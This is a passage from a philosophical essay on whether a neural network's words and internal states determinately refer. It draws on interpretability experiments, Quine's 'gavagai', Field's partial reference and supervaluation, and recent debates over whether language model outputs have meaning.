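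The problem also affects trained language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of twelve units and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. In one experiment, a model had to name the villain opposed to the hero of *The Lion King*. Copying in activations from a question about the hero changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Across similar questions in three models, the whole group changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer alone, so the network did not keep the information in a single place.

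Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the kind of intervention matters. Setting twelve units to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve activations with those from a question about a different capital had almost no effect either. The model's preference depended on these units being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. In the rabbit-counter, copying in values from an empty field is therefore a better test than setting the signals to zero.

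Researchers can still establish definite facts about how a network works. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out which claims a finite number of experiments can establish. A claim qualifies if the network's actual mechanism lies at a positive "information distance" from every mechanism that would make the claim false. This distance measures how strongly each trial, on average, tells two mechanisms apart. In one example, two networks had identical outputs at the moment of testing, so tests of input and output at that moment could not distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

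He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to perfect accuracy on one task and measured the smallest set of units that carried the crucial variable. This set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, they established 220 of 223 claims about circuits.

The results on circuits, algorithms and maps concern computational structure, meaning which steps a network carries out and where in the network they occur. Structure bears on reference indirectly, since a network that never groups the parts of a rabbit is unlikely to represent whole rabbits. But two researchers could agree about every step of the computation and still disagree about whether the network's states stand for rabbits or rabbit parts.

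### Relabelling what the states stand for

Suppose researchers have solved all the structural problems and found the right causal model of the rabbit-counter. They have a map t from activations to high-level variables, such as which animal a tag stands for. They also have a mechanism M, which gives the next values of those variables from the present ones. Now let f be a one-to-one relabelling of the values, which replaces each rabbit with its tailless part. If N is the network's own next step and a is its present activations, the argument runs as follows:

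1. The original model is correct, so t(N(a)) = M(t(a)). Running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then applying the mechanism.
2. The new map is t followed by f. The new mechanism is f M f⁻¹, which undoes the relabelling, applies M and relabels the result.
3. Applied to f(t(a)), the new mechanism gives f(M(t(a))), because f⁻¹ cancels the first f.
4. By the first step, this equals f(t(N(a))), which is what we get by running the network and then using the new map.

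The new model is therefore correct whenever the old one is, including under interventions. An edit that changes a tag from the brown rabbit to the white one in the old model changes it from the brown rabbit's tailless part to the white one's in the new model. The change to the activations is the same, so both models predict the same output.

Geiger and colleagues prove that a one-to-one translation of a causal model preserves the effects of corresponding interventions. They also note that applying two correct translations in succession gives another correct translation. In their example, a model stores its two inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees, and turning the axes back makes its mechanism easier to read. Replacing rabbits with their tailless parts leaves the mechanism equally simple, so a preference for simple models cannot exclude that replacement.

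The restrictions that help with structure do not help here. The relabelling can leave the pixels and the printed numbers alone and apply only to the variables in between. If t is linear in the activations, the new map uses the same linear reading and only assigns different referents to the results. It also works exactly as well as t on new pictures. Méloux and colleagues left relabellings such as swapping 0 and 1 out of their count because they regarded them as trivial. That is sensible for determining which logic gates a network implements, but relabellings matter for Quine's question because the labels specify what the states are about.

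In He and colleagues' theory, the information distance between the rival interpretations is zero, because they predict the same outcome for every intervention. A test that allows a 5 per cent risk of error would then let us assert that the tag stands for the rabbit, and not its tailless part, at most 5 per cent of the time, however many trials we ran. No number of interventions could therefore establish that claim.

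Another test is to change the picture of the rabbit instead of the network. If erasing the tail weakens the network's response, this doesn't show that the network represents the tail, because the tail could be evidence of something else, as smoke is evidence of fire. A rabbit's tail is usually attached to the rest of the rabbit, so a network that represented only parts without the tail could still detect them more reliably by responding to tails.

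The relabelling argument does not settle whether there is no fact about the referent or a fact that interventions cannot reveal. As Lewis replied to Putnam, a constraint outside the model could exclude an interpretation that fits every sentence in it. Chalmers's two principles are constraints of this kind, but they do not exclude the tailless part. The tag correlates with the tailless part as well as it does with the rabbit, and a robot that used the tag to pick up the rabbit would pick up both. Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies. His interpreter may also consider the network's history, including the captions from which it learned the word "rabbit". If the people who wrote those captions referred to whole rabbits, the network might inherit the referent from them, as Chalmers suggests language models arguably do with the meanings of their words. We would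 then have to explain how the people who wrote the captions referred to whole rabbits.

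## How indeterminate the content of an unconscious network would be

If only conscious experience can fix what a word refers to, and a network has no experience, its word "rabbit" may still mean something. The American philosopher Hartry Field argued that a word can refer to several things at once without referring exclusively to any of them, which we can call partial reference. How much content the network has then depends on how many things each word partially refers to, and on whether its sentences still have definite truth conditions.

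### Newton's "mass" and Quine's "gavagai"

Field introduced the idea in 1973 with an example from physics. Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same however fast an observer is moving. According to relativity, no single quantity satisfies both claims. Suppose a particle with a proper mass (its mass at rest) of 4 units flies past at six tenths of the speed of light. Its relativistic mass, which increases with speed, is 5 units. Its momentum is 5 times its velocity, so relativistic mass fits Newton's first claim. But for an observer travelling alongside the particle, its relativistic mass is 4, so only proper mass fits the second.

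Thomas Kuhn thought that such changes made the two theories hard to compare. In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, he says that the laws physicists derive from Einstein's theory for low speeds are not really Newton's laws. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field answered that no fact determines which quantity Newtonians referred to by "mass", and that the word partially referred to both. The two quantities are almost equal at everyday speeds, so ordinary measurements gave Newton no reason to distinguish them.

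Field could still say which Newtonian sentences are true. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true whether "mass" refers to relativistic mass or proper mass. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false. The claim that mass does not vary with the observer is also neither, because it is true only of proper mass. But the conjunction of the two claims is false on either reading, so Newton's theory is false even though neither claim is false by itself.

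In 1974 Field applied this approach to "gavagai". Quine had concluded that a word refers to something only relative to a manual of translation. Field argued that such relative reference is incoherent, and that anyone who accepts Quine's indeterminacy should replace reference with a more general relation between words and things. "Gavagai" would partially refer both to rabbits and to their undetached parts, and we could still define truth in terms of that relation.

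### Two interpretations and their mixtures

The general method is called supervaluation. Smith and Brogaard describe it as the standard framework for vagueness in what names and similar expressions refer to, and trace it to Bas van Fraassen and Kit Fine. In one of their examples, a drinking glass has soap particles on it. Nothing settles whether the particles are part of the glass, but "The glass is on the table" is true either way.

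Let A be the set of acceptable interpretations, each of which interprets every word of the language at once. Then:

- A sentence is true if it is true on every interpretation in A, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.
- A word partially refers to a thing if at least one interpretation in A makes that thing its referent, or one of the things it applies to.

Suppose a field contains two rabbits, and that the only parts of a rabbit are again its two ears, four feet and tail. Let A contain just two interpretations. On the first, "gavagai" applies to rabbits and "is the same as" means identity. On the second, "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts and "is the same as" means "is part of the same rabbit as". The last two columns show the results of taking one word's meaning from each interpretation.

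| Sentence | Rabbits, identity | Parts, "part of the same rabbit" | Parts, identity | Rabbits, "part of the same rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are exactly two gavagai" | true | true | false | false |
| "This gavagai is the same as that one" (pointing to an ear, then a foot, of one rabbit) | true | true | false | false |
| "Every gavagai is the same as itself" | true | true | true | false |

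All three sentences are true on both interpretations in A, so they are true. The mixtures go wrong in different ways. Parts counted by ordinary identity come to fourteen. Whole rabbits are not among the seven parts, so if "same" means "part of the same rabbit", a rabbit is not even the same as itself. (We could repair this second mixture by counting a rabbit as a part of itself, but that would not help the first.)

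The indeterminacy of the two words is therefore linked. A list of what each word partially refers to would allow all four combinations, but only two are acceptable. This is why supervaluation uses interpretations of the whole language rather than choosing a referent for each word separately.

Reading "rabbit" as referring to loose parts fails on some longer sentences, such as Fodor's about rabbits and ears, but mapping each rabbit to its tailless part links words in the same way and preserves the truth value of every sentence. Newton's "mass" had only two candidate referents, yet some of his sentences were neither true nor false. A network's "rabbit" could have many more candidates with every sentence still either true or false.

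### Admitting every permutation

If the network has no experience, something else has to determine which interpretations are in A. Causal relations might partly determine this. The candidates for the referent of "Ruby" would then all be where one particular rabbit is, and would include the rabbit, the sum of its parts and its tailless part. *The Price of Inscrutability* calls this moderate inscrutability. On extreme inscrutability, causal relations do not restrict reference either, and any permutation of the objects gives an acceptable interpretation. For every object, some permutation sends the rabbit to it, so "Ruby" partially refers to every object.

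One difference between moderate and extreme indeterminacy is how much we can truly say about the referent. If the indeterminacy is moderate, we can say that the network's "Ruby" refers to something furry in the field, because every candidate is furry and in the field. If it is extreme, we can say only what is true of everything.

Even then, whole sentences keep their truth conditions, because each permutation reinterprets the other words to match. So if a network prints "There are two rabbits in the field" when there are three, its sentence is false on every acceptable interpretation. On the view that the network has no content at all, it has printed nothing false, and any mistake exists only in the reader's interpretation.

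A defender of the no-content view should therefore ask what gives the network's sentences their truth conditions. The usual answer is interpretationism, the theory that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best fits how speakers use its sentences. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, treats radical inscrutability as a problem for theories of this kind, not as a fully general result. If patterns of use can settle truth conditions without help from experience, an unconscious network can have a good deal of content. If they cannot, A will also contain interpretations that differ over whole sentences, such as the one on which all talk is about numbers. Many of the network's sentences would then be neither true nor false, and the network would be much closer to having no content.

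Even given the permutations, reference could be parochial rather than indeterminate, a distinction Gamester and Williams draw in *Radical parochialism about reference*. On the parochial view, we use one scheme of reference and not another because of our own interests, not because the scheme is special. We could then say that a network's "Ruby" refers to the rabbit, but this would be partly a fact about which scheme we find useful.

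### The cost to ordinary inference

Extreme inscrutability is hard to believe. If it were true, someone could hold a red ball, poke it and say "That red ball is shiny", and the words would refer to the ball no more than to the Taj Mahal. Williams does not think this refutes the view, because a simple theory of what gives language its meaning might be worth some departure from common sense.

Williams is also not persuaded by a dilemma he draws from McGee. If we permute all possible objects together, a name may refer to something that does not exist. If we permute the objects of each possible world separately, a name may refer to different things in different worlds, and most philosophers deny that ordinary names do this. Williams replies that we already refer to Beethoven, who does not exist now, and that the evidence about names consists mostly of the truth conditions of sentences, which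 the permutations preserve.

Williams does think the effect on reasoning is too serious to accept. Suppose that on one acceptable interpretation "Billy" always refers to the Taj Mahal, and on another it always refers to the Great Wall of China. We can splice the two into a third, which follows the first interpretation until midnight and the second afterwards. At any moment the spliced interpretation matches one of the originals, so it gives every sentence its usual truth conditions. If that is enough to make an interpretation acceptable, there is no fact about whether "Billy" kept the same referent overnight.

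This does not follow just from there being no fact about what "Billy" refers to. The indeterminacy could have been linked, as it is with "gavagai" and "same", so that every acceptable interpretation kept the referent constant. The splicing shows that the indeterminacy is not linked in this way.

Williams then argues as follows:

1. Some particular pieces of reasoning are determinately in good logical order, such as "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female".
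2. Reasoning takes time, and it is in good logical order only if its words keep their extensions from beginning to end. "It is now five o'clock" does not support the same sentence an hour later.
3. So the words in some pieces of reasoning determinately keep their extensions.
4. If extreme inscrutability were true, no words would determinately do so.
5. So extreme inscrutability is false.

This would affect a language model that writes out its premises and conclusion in sequence just as it affects a person. But a defender of extreme inscrutability can question the second step. The spliced interpretation never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, because when the referent of "Annie" changes at midnight, the interpretation of "is female" changes too, so "Annie is female" keeps the same truth conditions. The defender could therefore require only that whole sentences keep their truth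 conditions, which is enough to guarantee that a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion.

That seems a good reply to the objection that reasoning would become unreliable. But it leaves us without a natural explanation of why the reasoning works, which is that "Annie" refers to the same person each time. That loss may be acceptable for a theory on which only whole sentences have settled content.

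Moderate inscrutability need not have even this consequence, because whatever excludes the wild candidates may also exclude spliced interpretations. For example, if naturalness helps to select interpretations, it counts against one on which a name refers to a rabbit stage now and an undetached part a minute later, which is less natural than one on which the name refers to a rabbit stage both times. The network's "Ruby" could then determinately keep its referent, even though nothing settled which of the candidates that referent was.

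### Stating the theory

Another objection is that nobody could state such a theory without a determinate language. McGinn observes in *Indeterminacy* that the argument about "rabbit" assumes that a rabbit is definitely not an undetached rabbit part. Otherwise the two interpretations would not be rivals. Permutation arguments also tend to construct the deviant interpretations from the "intended" one, although their conclusion is that no interpretation has that status.

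Williams answers the second point by restating the argument. For any interpretation that fits the facts about whole sentences, a permuted version fits them too. The argument then needs only the premise that some interpretation fits, and it doesn't have to specify which. Williams finds the objection stronger against a different thesis, that there is no fact about whether "everything" ranges over a larger or a smaller domain. To describe the two domains, a theorist has to talk about everything in both, which the thesis says nobody determinately does.

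The objection is weak if only an unconscious network's words are indeterminate. If experience fixes reference, the people describing the network have a determinate language, so they can say that its "Ruby" partially refers to both a rabbit and a tailless part of it, and mean exactly that. The objection is stronger against Quine, who held that the reference of everyone's words is inscrutable, including his own.

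### Borrowing reference from the writers of the training text

Perhaps a language model's words refer to whatever the words in its training text referred to, since conscious people wrote that text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this derivative reference in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and so does the name in every printed copy of the book. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the name in the accidental copies refers to him too. No one has to intend this, because a suitable causal chain links the copies to the original.

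A language model also writes sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human text. Its "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, but if it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole is meaningless, because only chance put the words together. The other takes a human sentence and changes the name. Its sentence "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. They argue that a language model's new sentences can derive meaning from its training text in a similar way, if the model responds to the right large-scale features of that text and reproduces them.

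A causal link to rabbits is also a link to their parts. But if the model borrows reference, the causal chain behind its word "rabbit" leads back to other people's uses of the word, and the model's word inherits whatever those uses referred to. If experience made the writers' word refer to whole rabbits, the model's word can refer to whole rabbits even if the model has no experience. If the writers' word was indeterminate, the model's is too. Those who hold that only experience fixes reference would have to accept that one person's experience can fix the reference of words produced elsewhere, but they presumably already accept this about photocopies.

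A network can borrow only some of its content from human writers. Lederman and Mahowald's claim is about printed words, and they distinguish words that refer from an agent who refers. The internal state a network uses to track a rabbit behind a bush is not a copy of anything a person wrote. A network trained only on photographs, without captions or labels, has no writers to borrow from.

Models can also invent a name for something new. The name's referent cannot come from the training text, because nobody there used the name for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. On interpretationist theories of mind, a system has these states if they explain its behaviour well, so Lederman and Mahowald take such cases as evidence that models have them. A defender of borrowing could answer that the model introduces the name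 with a description made of borrowed words, much as people use "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. But somebody has to use the description to introduce the name, and it is not obvious that a system without intentions can do this.

### Current positions on reference by language models

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models' words refer. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", and her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment, even if everyone around her misunderstands her. They extend this point to any string of sounds or marks, since it could belong to countless possible languages and only a speaker's intentions can determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. They argue that models lack such intentions, so nothing determines which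 interpretation of their output is correct.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people sometimes defer to others about what a word means. If Sita overheard the remark about the bat and repeats it, her word means whatever the first speaker meant. But they think this is rare for ambiguous words, and a model has learned from writers who used "bat" in both senses. Someone who thinks the model borrows its meanings from those writers can reply that the surrounding words connect its output with one group of writers rather than the other. That is plausible for a sentence about caves and wings, but less plausible for "A bat is stuck in the window" on its own.

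The argument from many interpretations also seems too weak to support their conclusion. Even if several interpretations are acceptable, supervaluation counts a sentence as true when it is true on all of them. To show that the output is meaningless, they also need to claim that without intentions there are no constraints on interpretation, or too few to settle the truth conditions of any sentence.

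Steffen Koch uses Kripke's account of names to defend the view that language models can borrow reference from human speakers. On that account, a speaker can refer to Einstein by picking up the name from others, even if everything the speaker believes about him is false. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that a model does not pick up names this way in training. The texts only supply data about which words tend to follow which, much as philosophy books would supply data to someone counting occurrences of "and". The essay still concludes that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat is built to display the temperature. On this view, an exact duplicate that came about by accident would say nothing true.

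The objection to Koch is not decisive, because a statistical process can still preserve what a name refers to if it keeps uses of the name connected with the right earlier uses. The appeal to designers does not by itself establish that the model's word "rabbit" refers to whole rabbits, because the designers intended the model to print true sentences, and every permutation of referents leaves the same sentences true. Their intention helps only if "rabbit" in their own thoughts already refers to whole rabbits, and then the model's word gets its reference from them instead of from the writers.

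Lederman and Mahowald report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think models come to refer mainly through training on human feedback, which passes on a standard of truth. Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the boldest position, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* that models such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and deny that models face a special problem of connecting symbols with the world. If they are right, models refer as people do. But we would make the same observations whether the model's "rabbit" referred to rabbits or to their tailless parts, so their argument does not settle how determinate the model's reference is.

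### If the network is conscious

Consciousness alone would not make a network's words determinate. Like Krzanowski's copyist of hieroglyphs, a network could be conscious without having the kind of experience that might fix reference. A conscious language model that had never received images might experience only patterns among words, and never a furry thing crossing the grass.

A conscious network with a camera would have more determinate content on Pautz's theory, which treats experience as evidence of what a creature believes. If the network saw a rabbit with its tail in view, the best interpretation of its thought would favour the whole rabbit over the rabbit minus its tail, but not over the sum of the rabbit's parts. Graham, Horgan and Tienson would require the network to have the cognitive phenomenology that goes with thinking of a rabbit. If it did, its thought would be determinate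 without any borrowing.

The network's thoughts and its printed words could then refer to different things. Suppose that whenever a conscious model wrote "rabbit", it had the experience that supposedly goes with thinking of an undetached rabbit part. On the determination thesis, it would be thinking of a rabbit part, but the word it printed might still refer to rabbits because the people who wrote its training text used the word that way. If a model with the usual experience could work in exactly the same way, neither the model's outputs nor any intervention on its activations would reveal the mismatch.
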